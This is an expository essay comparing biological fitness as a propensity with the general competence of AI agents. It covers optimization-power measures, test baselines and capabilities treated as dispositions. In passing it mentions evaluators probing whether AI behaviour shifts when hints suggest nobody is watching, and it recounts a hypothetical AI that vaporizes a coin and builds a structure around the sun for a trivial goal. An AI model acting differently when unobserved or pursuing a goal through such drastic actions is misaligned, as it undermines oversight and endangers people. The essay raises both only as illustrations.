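# General competence in AI agents as a propensity, compared with biological fitness

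## Fitness as a propensity, and the question it raises about AI agents

In evolutionary biology, fitness is an organism's capacity to survive and reproduce in its environment. Biologists use differences in fitness to explain why some kinds of organism spread through a population while others dwindle. Since the late 1970s, many philosophers of biology have held that fitness is a propensity, a probabilistic disposition to leave offspring, which an organism can have even if it dies without leaving any.

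AI research has a notion that looks similar. An AI agent is a system that takes actions to reach a goal, such as a program that is told to repair some software and works out the steps itself. People who build and study agents call some more generally competent than others, meaning that they can reach goals across more kinds of task and environment. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested measuring a system's intelligence by its "optimization power", roughly how far it pushes outcomes towards those it prefers (theorists often express this in bits). Muehlhauser (2013), in *What is Intelligence?*, explained the same term as an agent's ability to achieve goals across a range of environments.

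General competence may not be a definite property of an agent, beyond the list of things the agent has managed to do. Philosophers of biology have been arguing over the same doubt about fitness for much longer.

### The tautology problem

Herbert Spencer summed up Darwin's theory of natural selection in 1864 with the claim that the fittest survive. The claim has content only if being fit is different from surviving and reproducing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* recounts, biologists have often equated the two. C.H. Waddington wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". Gametes are eggs and sperm, so on this definition the claim means only that organisms that reproduce more reproduce more, which no observation could contradict. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsifiability the mark of a scientific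 theory, at first called natural selection unfalsifiable pseudoscience. He later accepted it as a respectable organizing principle for biology, though still an untestable one.

The theory also stops explaining anything. The peppered moth has a dark and a pale form, and the dark form leaves more offspring in woods where pollution has blackened the tree trunks. Suppose a biologist explains this by saying the dark moths are fitter there. If "fitter" means only that they leave more offspring, the biologist has just restated the fact.

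One way out is to define fitness without mentioning offspring. The encyclopedia takes such a definition from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, on which one organism is fitter than another if its traits solve the "design problems" of its environment more fully. But nobody can list these problems, because there is one for every feature of the environment that affects survival, probably an uncountable number. There is also no common scale for adding up the solutions. And the natural way to define a design problem is as one whose solution helps an organism leave descendants, which puts offspring back into the definition. Biologists have mostly preferred to count offspring because they can measure those.

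### The identical twins

In 1959 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a case that shows why fitness cannot be just the number of offspring an organism leaves. Two twins have the same genes, the same bodies and the same surroundings. A bomb or a falling tree kills one of them before it has any young, and the other goes on to have several. Sober (2019), in *Fitness and the Twins*, lays out the argument that philosophers have drawn from this case: the twins are equally fit but differ in reproductive success, so fitness and reproductive success are different properties. The number of offspring an organism actually leaves is usually called its realized fitness, and the twins differ only in that.

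Sober accepts the conclusion but denies that evolutionary theory commits anyone to the first premise. Twins with identical traits are guaranteed to be equally fit only if their environments are also identical, and no two environments are exactly alike. If one twin stood on a mountaintop and the other at its foot, the first was in more danger from lightning. Even if they stood side by side, their chances of being hit may have differed slightly. It is hard to say how finely an environment should be described, but the example does not seem to need the twins to be exactly equal in fitness. A tiny difference in exposure to lightning cannot account for the whole gap between no offspring and several, and the rest is due to luck.

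Sober's second complaint is that a single organism provides too little evidence of its own fitness. It lives only once, so estimating its fitness is like estimating a coin's bias from one toss. Biologists avoid this problem by studying traits, which many organisms share. If you toss a thousand coins once each, the proportion of heads is a close estimate of their average bias (the standard deviation is at most 0.016), even if the coins have different biases. Similarly, observing the lives of a thousand animals that share a trait can show how fit the trait is, even though the fitness of each animal remains unknown.

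### Dispositions and propensities

If fitness is not the number of offspring, it has to be something that explains that number. Most philosophers of biology have taken it to be a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. The standard example is fragility. A wine glass is fragile because it would very probably break if someone struck it hard enough (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*), and it is still fragile if it sits in a cupboard for fifty years. Fragility differs from colour in this way, since anyone can see that an apple is red now, but nobody can see an intact glass breaking.

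A propensity is a disposition whose outcomes are probabilistic. A bent coin might have a propensity of 0.7 to land heads, and it keeps that propensity even when it lands tails five times in a row or isn't being tossed. Likewise, an organism can have a strong propensity to leave offspring but leave none through bad luck.

The source of these probabilities is disputed. Robert Brandon and Scott Carson argued in 1996 that some are basic features of organisms that nothing deeper explains, which is how many physicists regard chance in quantum mechanics. According to the encyclopedia, there is no evidence for this, and the probabilities in studies of animal behaviour may only reflect what researchers do not know about the causes. Others trace the probabilities to the kind of chance found in thermodynamics. The propensity view of fitness probably does not depend on settling this dispute, since a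 coin's bias is a property of the coin and its tossing whether or not physics is fundamentally deterministic.

People who test AI systems use the word "propensity" in a different sense from philosophers. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), a capability is what a system can do and a propensity is what it tends to do. Voudouris and colleagues distinguish the two more precisely by saying that capabilities vary with the difficulty of a task, while propensities vary with the incentives in the situation, such as hints that nobody is watching. A philosopher would count both as propensities, because both are dispositions with probabilistic outcomes. "Inclination" is a less confusing word for what evaluators mean by "propensity". General competence, if it is a propensity at all, is the kind that evaluators call a capability.

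### The proposals of 1978 and 1979

Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty a year later, proposed that fitness is a propensity of this sort. The encyclopedia credits both with a comparative definition: *x* is fitter than *y* in environment *E* if *x* has a propensity greater than 0.5 to leave more offspring than *y* there. To give each organism a figure of its own, the interpretation in its original form takes the expected number of offspring:

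A(O,E) = Σ P(Qᵢ) × Qᵢ

Here A is the fitness (Brandon's word is "adaptedness") of organism O in environment E, each Qᵢ is a number of offspring that O might leave there, and P(Qᵢ) is its propensity to leave exactly that number. The formula multiplies each possible number by its probability and adds the results. Suppose a bird in a certain valley has a probability of 0.6 of leaving no offspring, 0.1 of leaving two and 0.3 of leaving five. Its fitness is (0.6 × 0) + (0.1 × 2) + (0.3 × 5) = 1.7. Its realized fitness, the number of offspring it actually leaves, will be 0, 2 or 5, most likely 0, but its fitness is 1.7 whichever of these occurs.

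The two formulations can rank the same organisms differently. If the bird has a rival that always leaves exactly one offspring, the rival's expected number is 1, so it is less fit by the formula. But the rival has a 0.6 chance of leaving more offspring than the first bird, so it is fitter by the comparative definition. Sober is therefore right to treat the move from a propensity to an expected number as a further step, which a supporter of the general idea can reject. One reason to reject it is that an average ignores variance, which also affects how well a type does. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, describes fitness by the whole distribution of propensities to leave different numbers of offspring.

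Understanding fitness this way let Brandon restate Spencer's slogan as the principle of natural selection: if *x* is fitter than *y* in an environment, then *x* will probably have more offspring than *y* there. His later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Natural Selection*, gives the principle a causal form. When variation among organisms is causally connected to differences in their ability to survive and reproduce, differences in reproduction will probably follow. This goes beyond observing that some variants reproduce more than others, because that observation alone doesn't show whether the variation was responsible or whether the result would recur if the process ran again.

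Mills and Beatty (1979), in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, held that the charge of circularity was mistaken, and Millstein agrees that the propensity view answers it. The argument is that a propensity to leave offspring is different from actually leaving them, and the two are linked only probabilistically. Critics can reply that the principle is still close to a truism. Substituting the comparative definition of fitness gives a statement that is hard to deny and hard to test: if *x* will more likely than not leave more offspring than *y*, then *x* will probably leave more offspring than *y*.

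The reply seems right about the principle but does less damage to the explanations. Some philosophers, including Sober, accept that the principle is a necessary truth but think it can still be part of causal explanations. The informative part is the particular claim that dark moths are fitter than pale ones in polluted woods, which could have been false. If true, it rules out luck as the main cause, supports a prediction about the next polluted wood, and points to something physical about the moths, which is that dark ones are harder for birds to see on dark bark. "The glass broke because it was fragile" is informative in the same modest way, since the glass might have been a tough one that somebody hit with a hammer.

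The circularity problem remains in a practical form. The encyclopedia's entry on fitness describes a hypothetical case in which biologists have put the fitnesses of two populations in the ratio 7 to 3, but the two leave equal numbers of offspring in the next generation. Chance, which biologists call drift, may explain the result, or the ratio may have been wrong. If the ratio came only from counting offspring in earlier generations, chance may have produced those counts too, and counts from still earlier generations have the same problem. Biologists therefore need evidence about fitness that does not come from counting offspring. For the moths, the eyesight of birds provides that evidence. The idea of design problems is vague, but it is still useful here.

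### The same question about AI agents

Suppose one AI agent completes 70 of 100 programming tasks and another completes 50, and someone explains the difference by saying that the first is more competent. If competence is defined as the success rate, the explanation only restates the result, as it does under Waddington's definition of fitness. If competence is a propensity, the explanation has the same modest content as the one about the moths. It rules out luck as the main cause, supports a prediction about the next hundred tasks, and attributes the difference to something about the agent, such as its training or tools.

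The twins example also applies to AI agents. Suppose two copies of one agent start the same task on two machines, and one machine loses power halfway through. One copy succeeds and the other fails, but nobody would conclude that the second was less competent.

| Evolutionary biology | AI agents |
|---|---|
| Organism | Agent |
| Offspring | Goals reached |
| Habitat | Task environment |
| Realized fitness | Observed rate of success |
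| Fitness, as a propensity to leave offspring | General competence, as a propensity to reach goals |
| The fitter organism will probably leave more offspring | The more competent agent will probably reach more of its goals |

Nobody seems to have applied the whole fitness debate to AI agents, though several writers have come close. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) uses "fitness" for how far an AI system propagates. A system can spread because it is cheap or hard to switch off, without being especially good at reaching goals, and defining fitness by actual spread is the kind of definition that caused the tautology problem. *Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) defines intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully, and ascribes it to an agent together with its surroundings. This is close to the right-hand column of the table, though it comes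 from the general philosophy of dispositions. A personal blog post, *Is Intelligence just Fitness?* (2025), explicitly compares intelligence with fitness, including the problem of circularity, and concludes that the only true test of whether someone will succeed is to let them try. Biologists who equated fitness with the offspring count were in much the same position before 1978. The pairings in the table are therefore inferences from the biology, and some are stronger than others.

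Sober grants that a biologist could measure the fitness of a single organism by cloning it many times and rearing the clones in identical environments, but treats this as possible only in principle. With software it is routine to run a thousand copies of one agent on one task, so the problem of the single life mostly disappears. The problem of the 7 to 3 ratio remains, because a thousand runs give a precise success rate on that task but don't explain what about the agent and the task produces it.

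The analogy between offspring and goals is much weaker. Every organism either leaves descendants or doesn't, and biologists can count them on one scale across species. Agents share no such outcome. One agent's goal may be to win at chess and another's to find cheap flights, and we can't infer either result from the other. Measuring the share of its own goals that each agent reaches would not help, because an agent with very easy goals would then count as extremely competent. For Dennett's design problems, leaving descendants at least determined what counted as a problem.

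Even in biology, counting offspring does not always work as a measure of fitness. A grove of aspens grows by sending out underground runners, and it is unclear whether a new trunk is an offspring or part of the same tree. Cases like this led the biologist Leigh Van Valen to propose control of energy as the common measure of fitness, and the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard to propose the persistence of a lineage through time. These are rival candidates for a single measure, but there is no obvious candidate for agents with different goals.

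*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) encounters this gap when it discusses adaptation. For a living thing, adapting means moving to a state that is better for survival or reproduction, as migrating birds do. For an AI agent, the paper's criterion is whether the range of tasks it can handle has widened. If a person and a machine both learn to recognize faces in Japan and can then recognize faces in Kenya and the Netherlands, both have adapted. The two can be compared on one scale only because the experimenter has set them the same task. Like most tests of AI systems, this measures how well an agent does what others ask of it. The alternative is to score each agent by how high the outcomes it brings about rank in its own preferences, as optimization power does.

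## What optimization power measures

Scoring each agent by its own preferences removes the need for a common unit to compare chess wins with cheap flights. In an October 2008 blog post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky described a way to do this by measuring how small a target the agent hits in the space of all possible outcomes.

The calculation starts from the agent's preference ordering, a ranking of possible outcomes from worst to best that may contain ties. It also needs a measure over those outcomes, which is a rule that gives every set of outcomes a size. (If the outcomes are finite in number, the size can simply be the count.) Take the outcome that the agent achieved, collect every outcome that it ranks at least as high, and divide the size of that collection by the size of the whole space. This gives the share of outcomes that would have been at least as good. Minus the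 base-2 logarithm of the share is the optimization power, in bits:

OP(x) = −log₂ (share of outcomes ranked at least as high as x)

Suppose a flight-booking agent chooses among 1,024 itineraries, each equally likely under a random choice, and books the fourth best by its own ranking. Counting the one it booked, four itineraries are at least that good, which is 4/1,024, or 1/256, of the total. Since 256 is 2⁸, the agent scores 8 bits. It would have scored 10 bits for the best itinerary and 9 for the second best. The worst would have scored 0, because every itinerary is at least as good as the worst.

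Logarithms keep the numbers manageable, since the shares are often very small. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, noted that hardly any of the ways to arrange the roughly 10²⁹ atoms in a Toyota Corolla make a car. Logarithms also let the scores of independent tasks be added. If an agent hits a target covering a quarter of the outcomes in one task and an eighth in another, it has hit 1/32 of the combined outcomes, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

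Agents with very easy goals no longer look extremely competent on this measure. If an agent ranks half of all outcomes as tied for best, it can't score more than 1 bit.

### From an outcome to a disposition

The 8 bits describe one thing that happened, as realized fitness does. An agent that books at random lands in the top four once in 256 tries, and then it earns at least 8 bits too. Its average score isn't even zero. When outcomes vary continuously, the share at or above a randomly chosen outcome is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and the average score is

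−∫₀¹ log₂ u du = 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits.

(The average is almost the same with 1,024 separate outcomes.) Defining an agent's power as the score it achieved therefore repeats the mistake of defining fitness as the number of offspring.

One commenter on the original post proposed calling the score on a single occasion the "optimization pressure exerted" and defining power as the expected score. A machine that solves a puzzle with eight equally likely positions earns 3 bits. If it solves the puzzle twice, its scores add up to 6 bits, but running it twice doesn't make it twice as powerful. Averaging the scores from a few runs can also mislead. If a second machine ends one rank short of the solution on two runs, for 2 bits each, and solves the puzzle on the third, it averages 7/3 bits, though it might solve the puzzle 99.99% of the time in the long run and have been unlucky.

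Brandon, Mills and Beatty made this repair to fitness, and the comparison suggests a more general version. For a given agent and environment, let X be the outcome the agent brings about. X is random, so the score OP(X) is too. The agent's optimization power, understood as a propensity, is the whole probability distribution of that score. The expected score is one summary of it, as expected offspring is one summary of fitness. This definition distinguishes an agent that books at random from one that reliably finds the fourth-best itinerary. Both may score 8 bits on a single booking, but the random booker has only a 1 in 2⁸⁰ chance of doing at least that well ten times in a row.

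Yudkowsky wrote that highly optimized events are strong evidence of an optimizing process. A commenter objected that this resembles a common misuse of p-values. If we knew that any optimizer present would score at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome would be evidence against an optimizer, even though an outcome that good has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of arising without one. The objection seems right. To judge what a single score reveals about the disposition, we have to compare how probable the actual outcome is with an optimizer and without one.

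Yudkowsky also suggested taking luck out of the assessment by judging an agent's plan instead of its result. An observer would work out what fraction of all possible plans have an expected value at least as high as the agent's. But if the agent knows better than the observer how its plan will turn out, the observer will underrate the plan. The main sign of this would be that the agent keeps doing better than the observer expected.

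### The baseline

In the flight example, the share came from counting itineraries. Yudkowsky also described the measure as how improbable an outcome would be without any optimization, which can give a very different number. Suppose the agent replaced older software that found an equally good itinerary one time in four. The agent's booking scores 8 bits compared with a random choice, but only 2 bits compared with the old software. If nobody would have booked anything without the agent, the probability of an outcome this good is zero and the score is infinite.

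Researchers have used many baselines, several of which appear in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). Researchers who study side effects try to stop agents from changing their surroundings unnecessarily, and they often use what would happen if the agent did nothing as the baseline. In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy proposed comparing an agent with one that hands every decision to a human. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) starts from a distribution that gives every state of the world a nonzero probability, which rules out infinite scores. Optimizing power is then a number *k* that sets how far probability shifts towards states the agent values, with no shift at *k* = 0. This definition is useful for proving theorems, but it gives no way to work out the *k* of a real agent.

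*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) gives a physical version of the idea. It measures how much an agent's actions raise the probability of futures that are valid in the domain but unlikely under "passive dynamics". The quantity is defined only after someone specifies the baseline, the level of description, the criterion of validity and the resolution of the observations.

Two commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a May 2023 post, raised objections to baselines. The first thought that finding the right default distribution was more or less the whole problem. Getting a taco is easier in Berkeley than in a desert, and a baseline that reflects this must already account for which tasks are difficult. The second worried that the score depends on what the observer knows, since someone who fully understood an agent would never be surprised by what it did. The reply was that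 the probabilities should be calculated as if there were no optimizer, whether or not the observer believes this.

The reply works well when we can measure the baseline by experiment. In a test environment, we can run a thousand trials with the agent switched off and record what happens. But we can't rerun the last five years of a company's history without the agent that managed its purchasing.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong identified a further difficulty with the measure in 2012. If an outcome is a complete state of the world, it includes the agent. A world where the agent booked a flight is then a different outcome from one where the same booking came about without the agent, and the baseline gives the first world zero probability. To compare the two worlds, we have to ignore the agent's presence and count them as the same outcome, but it is unclear which other differences we should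 also ignore.

### Whose preferences, and how we know them

Suppose you flip a coin thirty times and someone claims that a mind wanted exactly the sequence that came up. The mind then scores 30 bits, because it hit one outcome in 2³⁰. If we infer preferences from outcomes like this, every agent always gets what it wants and is as powerful as it could be, which is the tautology problem again. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point in a comment to Yudkowsky. He argued that unless we limit the preferences we consider, we can explain any behaviour as the optimization of something.

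Yudkowsky answered that a claim about preferences must help us predict things. Stating the thirty-flip goal takes as many bits as listing the flips, so we gain nothing by supposing that a mind produced them. If an agent books cheap flights every week, though, a short description of its goal predicts many bookings. He added that most things we find useful to call optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than the time between our observations.

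This seems a good answer for agents with simple and stable goals. For others, we may have to say in advance which preferences we will consider. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* does this with a related quantity, how goal-directed a system is, which it defines relative to a known utility function or a chosen class of them. (A utility function gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it.)

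An agent's preferences limit its score, even when we know what they are. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin does not land heads on its next flip. The AI could vaporize the coin and then build a vast structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin was really gone. It would still score only about 1 bit, the most its goal allows, because half of the possible outcomes already satisfied that goal. Bits therefore don't provide a common scale for agents with different goals. If two agents are identical except that one has fussier preferences, the fussier one can get a much higher score.

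Armstrong raised a related objection in *How to measure optimisation power*, a May 2012 post. The measure reflects how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is, so an AI could beat a human solution by ten thousand bits and produce something only slightly better. Commenters replied that this is due to the problem, not a defect in the measure. If half of all possible solutions are worth at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, the first bit gets nearly all the value and a hundred more bits add very little. They are right, but this means an agent's score in bits is not enough to tell how much it will change the world.

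### How the outcomes are divided

The score also depends on how many possibilities we count. One commenter on the 2008 post gave the example of searching for a program that compresses the human genome. Allowing programs of up to 10 gigabytes instead of 1 probably doesn't change the difficulty, since the longer programs are of no interest. But if every program counts equally, the larger space adds about 72 billion bits to the score for finding the same program.

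Another commenter, Toby, compared two tasks that each require an output of 10 million bits. In the first, all the bits must be the same, so only two outputs qualify and success counts as 9,999,999 bits of optimization power. In the second, the output must be a music file that sounds nice. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, though the task is clearly harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task is easy only for someone who sees the short program that solves it. The first task would be harder if you had to guess at random and could learn only whether each guess was right.

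Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected that a tiny target in an enormous space is easy to hit if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to hit if the slopes are misleading. Phil Goetz gave the example of finding the vector with the smallest length. The answer is the zero vector however many dimensions we add, so a trivial program can score arbitrarily many bits of optimization power. Legg concluded that such a program was plainly not a "powerful mind".

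Legg thought that only strong believers in the "no free lunch" theorem could deny this. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if an algorithm does better than others on one class of problems, it does worse on another. If every conceivable problem mattered equally, problems with smooth slopes would deserve no more attention than problems with misleading ones. But the problems agents actually face have a lot of structure, and skilled agents exploit it.

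Yudkowsky replied by separating how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization went into the solution, and how much intelligence that took. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov, made one large effort and could then win game after game by pressing a button, but the computer still had to find good moves in every game. The distinction is reasonable, but it concedes Legg's point about competence, because a trivial program can get a huge score on one problem.

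A commenter gave a better response, suggesting that agents be scored over a whole class of spaces. On a landscape with one hill, a program that only steps uphill finds the top as reliably as one that surveys the whole map. Over many mountain ranges, however, it will often get stuck on minor peaks, so its average score will be lower than the surveying program's. The propensity version of the measure can include this, since the environment it refers to may contain many landscapes.

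### Resources and the boundary of the agent

The basic measure does not account for the resources used to reach a result. Tim Tyler pointed out in a comment on *Optimization* that the best algorithm by this measure is therefore usually an exhaustive search, which tries every possibility and picks the best. Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used and calling the result intelligence. He thought evolution was stupid by human standards, even though it produced the butterfly, because it needed millions of species and an immense amount of time.

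Armstrong defended measuring optimization power without dividing it by the resources used. He argued that if an AI will be destroyed in a year unless it produces something, and it spends the year on an unfinished exhaustive search, it achieves nothing and scores zero, so the score already reflects the time it used. The critic replied that ten minutes of exhaustive search and ten years of it would then get different scores, so the metric is undefined until we state the limits. Armstrong accepted this for algorithms considered in the abstract, but said the score belongs to a particular system, including its code, hardware and available power.

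Division has its own problem, because bits are logarithmic. Suppose an agent makes N random tries and keeps the best. With continuous outcomes, its average score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)/ln 2 bits, which is 10.8 bits for a thousand tries and 20.8 for a million. Dividing by the number of tries makes the million-try search look about 520 times less efficient than the thousand-try search, even though both use the same method. It would be fairer to subtract the average score of a random search with the same number of tries from the agent's score, so that random search always averages zero.

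It is also hard to say which resources belong to the agent. Hanson wondered how optimization power differs from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely goals. Another commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now get far more of what he wants than Einstein could, but he is no cleverer than before. In a third example, two identical computers are buried on the moon, and only one has enough energy nearby to get itself out. That computer is the more powerful agent if we count the energy as part of it, but the two are equally powerful if we count the energy as part of the environment.

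Yudkowsky accepted that power and intelligence can vary separately. A man who loses his limbs becomes less powerful but not less intelligent. Biologists make a similar distinction when they describe an organism's fitness as relative to its habitat. We have to state whether an AI agent keeps its tools, money and computing time when it moves to a new environment.

### Rival measures

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes. Achieving the second-best of three outcomes seems more impressive if it is almost as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst, but the score is the same. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore looks for a measure that uses utilities. Utilities, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, have no natural zero or unit, so a sensible measure should not change when we add a constant to every utility or multiply them all by a positive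 constant.

One candidate measure in the post subtracts the worst outcome's utility from every outcome's utility. It then multiplies each result by the outcome's default probability, finds the share of the total contributed by outcomes at least as good as the achieved one, and takes minus the logarithm of that share. With three equally likely outcomes of utility 0, 3 and 4, achieving the best one scores −log₂(4/7), or 0.81 bits. Adding a catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 and zero default probability raises the score for the same achievement to 1.58 bits, although an outcome that cannot happen should not affect the score. The post describes the effect as making the score arbitrarily low, but by its own definition the score rises towards the value given by Yudkowsky's measure.

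A second candidate comes from John Wentworth, who showed how to turn any utility function into a probability distribution, so that maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing a quantity measured in bits. The difference in bits between two actions is the difference in their expected utilities. But if we multiply all the utilities by ten, we get ten times as many bits, so the number of bits means nothing by itself.

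The follow-up, *Optimisation Measures*, appeared in August 2023 and lists the conditions that a good measure should meet. It compares a default probability distribution over outcomes with the distribution that results from an agent's action, and has six formal conditions:

- Continuity: small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
- Invariance under scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
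- Invariance under translation: adding a constant to all utilities leaves the score unchanged.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility: an action scores zero if its expected utility equals that of the default.
- Strict monotonicity: an action with higher expected utility gets a higher score.
- Convex-linearity: if an agent mixes two actions with certain probabilities, the score of the mixture is the average of their scores, weighted by those probabilities.

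A seventh, informal condition is that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". To be interesting, it has to offer some insight that we could not easily get from expected utility itself.

The six formal conditions do not contradict each other. *Optimisation Measures* proves that a measure satisfies all six if and only if it is the expected value of the agent's utility function, with the zero and the unit chosen so that the default scores zero. A simple example is

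OP = (E_a[u] − E_p[u]) / (u(x₁) − u(x₂))

where E_a[u] is the expected utility of the action, E_p[u] is that of the default, and x₁ and x₂ are two fixed outcomes of which x₁ is better. This is a perfectly good formula, but it is only expected utility on a new scale. The conflict is therefore between the six formal conditions taken together and the demand for something interesting. Since that demand is informal, the post treats the theorem as moderately strong evidence, not proof, that nobody can meet all seven.

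Scott Garrabrant's proposal drops the convex-linearity condition. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, to measure how far an action disturbs the default distribution, regardless of any goal. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least the same expected utility, so any disturbance beyond that doesn't count. For actions that make things worse, Garrabrant adds a negative score based on the smallest disturbance that would restore the default expected utility. The combined measure meets the other five formal conditions.

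*Optimisation Measures* argues against Yudkowsky's measure with a case that shows how much the choice of definition matters. Three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4, and are equally likely by default. One action guarantees the outcome with utility 3, and another gives equal chances of 0 and 4. The table applies each definition to this case.

| Measure | Default | Middle outcome guaranteed | Even chance of worst or best |
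|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 2.33 | 3 | 2 |
| Yudkowsky, expected bits | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Utility-weighted, expected bits | 0.27 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Rescaled expected utility (x₁ best, x₂ worst) | 0 | 0.17 | −0.08 |
| Garrabrant, bits | 0 | 0.14 | −0.02 |

On Yudkowsky's measure, the gamble scores highest, and the guaranteed middle outcome, which has the highest expected utility, scores below the default. One commenter on the earlier post defended using rankings alone, arguing that optimization is just movement up an ordering and that only agents choosing between gambles need utilities. But AI agents choose between gambles all the time, so this defence doesn't help much here.

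Strict monotonicity is also open to dispute. A commenter asked why getting a menial job should count as more optimization than robbing someone at gunpoint and escaping, which is harder, just because the job pays better. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization. The exchange suggests that people use "optimization power" both for achieving difficult things and for achieving valued things, and that no formula will satisfy both uses.

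Garrabrant's measure has a drawback if we want to score single outcomes, because an action's score is no longer the average of the scores of its possible results. This hardly matters for a propensity, because there we want to measure a distribution over outcomes, and his measure applies directly to distributions.

Another option is to measure regret, the gap between an agent's payoff and that of the best possible strategy, as one reader suggested in the comments on *What is optimization power, formally?*, a 2014 post. This avoids assuming a default for what would happen without the agent, but it requires knowing what the best strategy would achieve. In the same discussion, Armstrong said that optimization power is a good informal concept as long as nobody takes it too literally.

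### When one agent is more powerful than another

"Agent A is more powerful than agent B" is incomplete, just as "*x* is fitter than *y*" is incomplete without a habitat. To complete it, we have to specify an environment and a budget of time, hardware and tools. We also need a ranking of outcomes that specifies which differences between them to ignore. Each agent then has a definite probability of reaching each level of the ranking or higher.

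Sometimes these probabilities are enough to rank the agents. If A is at least as likely as B to reach every level, its expected score in bits is at least as high whatever baseline we choose, because the score never falls as the outcome improves. If A is ahead at some levels and B at others, some baselines favour A and others favour B. With the three outcomes above equally likely by default, the gamble scores higher than the guaranteed middle outcome, by 0.79 bits to 0.58. If the default instead gives the worst outcome a probability of 0.9 and the other two 0.05 each, the guaranteed outcome scores higher, by 3.32 bits to 2.16. To rank the agents in such cases, we have to justify one baseline, or use utilities and say how much better each level is than the one below.

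This way of avoiding the choice of baseline does not work for agents with different goals, because they rank outcomes differently. We can still subtract one score from the other, but the difference may only reflect that one agent's goals are harder to satisfy. To compare their competence, we would have to give both agents the same goals and see how well they do.

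## What it takes for a capability to be a disposition

When two agents with the same goals take the same test, it isn't obvious what property of the agents their scores measure. Voudouris and colleagues discuss a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) that solves 62.5% of the problems in MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition questions. If the collection is a fair sample of maths problems, the model should solve about 62.5% of other fair samples too. But we can't work out from the score how likely the model is to solve a problem that is longer or more abstract than usual. They compare this to someone measuring the temperature of tea without a thermometer, who dips eight things into the cup, including a piece of chocolate and a hand, finds that five of them react, and concludes that the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. That percentage depends on which objects were dipped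 as well as on how hot the tea is.

### A capability as a function

Voudouris and colleagues argue that a capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A disposition has a causal basis, which for the glass is the way its molecules bond. It comes in degrees, since glasses can be more or less fragile. We can also compare two things in respect of it, provided that we hit them equally hard. The general form is

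p(v | π, θ)

which is the probability of a behaviour v, given the features π of the context and the features θ of the system. For a glass, v is breaking, π includes the force of the blow, and θ includes the thickness of the glass. The capability is the whole function, which gives a probability of success for every context, even those that never occur. A test score is just an average of this function over whatever tasks the test contains.

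To measure a capability, an evaluator has to decide which system to test, guess which features of the tasks affect success, and then vary those features while the system stays the same. The evaluator must also measure the features without looking at how the system performs. Otherwise the tautology problem returns, because if "difficult" only means that the system fails, difficulty cannot explain the failure. (Voudouris and colleagues object on this ground to statistical methods that infer difficulty from failure rates.)

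Their main illustration is arithmetic. The behaviour v is giving the right final answer to a multi-step problem, and π consists of the number of steps, the number of digits and the complexity of the carrying. The probability of success might drop suddenly beyond a certain number of steps, or fall gradually as the numbers get longer. An evaluator could report the whole function or a summary, such as the largest number of steps at which the system still nearly always succeeds. The illustration is hypothetical, but researchers at Google have measured part of such a function.

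### Adding long numbers

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked seven language models, all from 2025 or earlier, to add pairs of random numbers. Each model received 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. All the models except one that could run code became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made some errors at 20 digits.

Two kinds of mistake account for 92.4% of the errors by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those by OpenAI's GPT-5. In the first, the model shifts one of the numbers sideways, so the digits don't line up in the right columns. In the second, it carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when a column adds up to 10. Columns with these totals, which Bie and colleagues call "close carries", make up about a fifth of all columns.

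Bie and colleagues proposed that a model gets each close carry wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all n right is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.02, for example, that chance is about 90% with five close carries and 74% with fifteen. They chose p for each model to match its error rate on problems with exactly fifteen close carries, then checked whether the formula also predicted how many the model would get right before its first error. The match was close for Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, but less exact for several others, which made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry.

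This is a small example of what Voudouris and colleagues have in mind. Anyone can count the close carries in a problem before a model attempts it. That count and p, which is a property of the model, together give a probability of success.

It can be hard to guess the right features, though. GPT-5 was more accurate on numbers whose digit count was a multiple of three, probably because it receives numbers in blocks of three digits, with a shorter block at the end if any digits are left over. So it may be less accurate with 61-digit numbers than with 63-digit ones. The features that make a task difficult can differ between systems, just as the colour of tree bark affects the survival of moths but not of earthworms.

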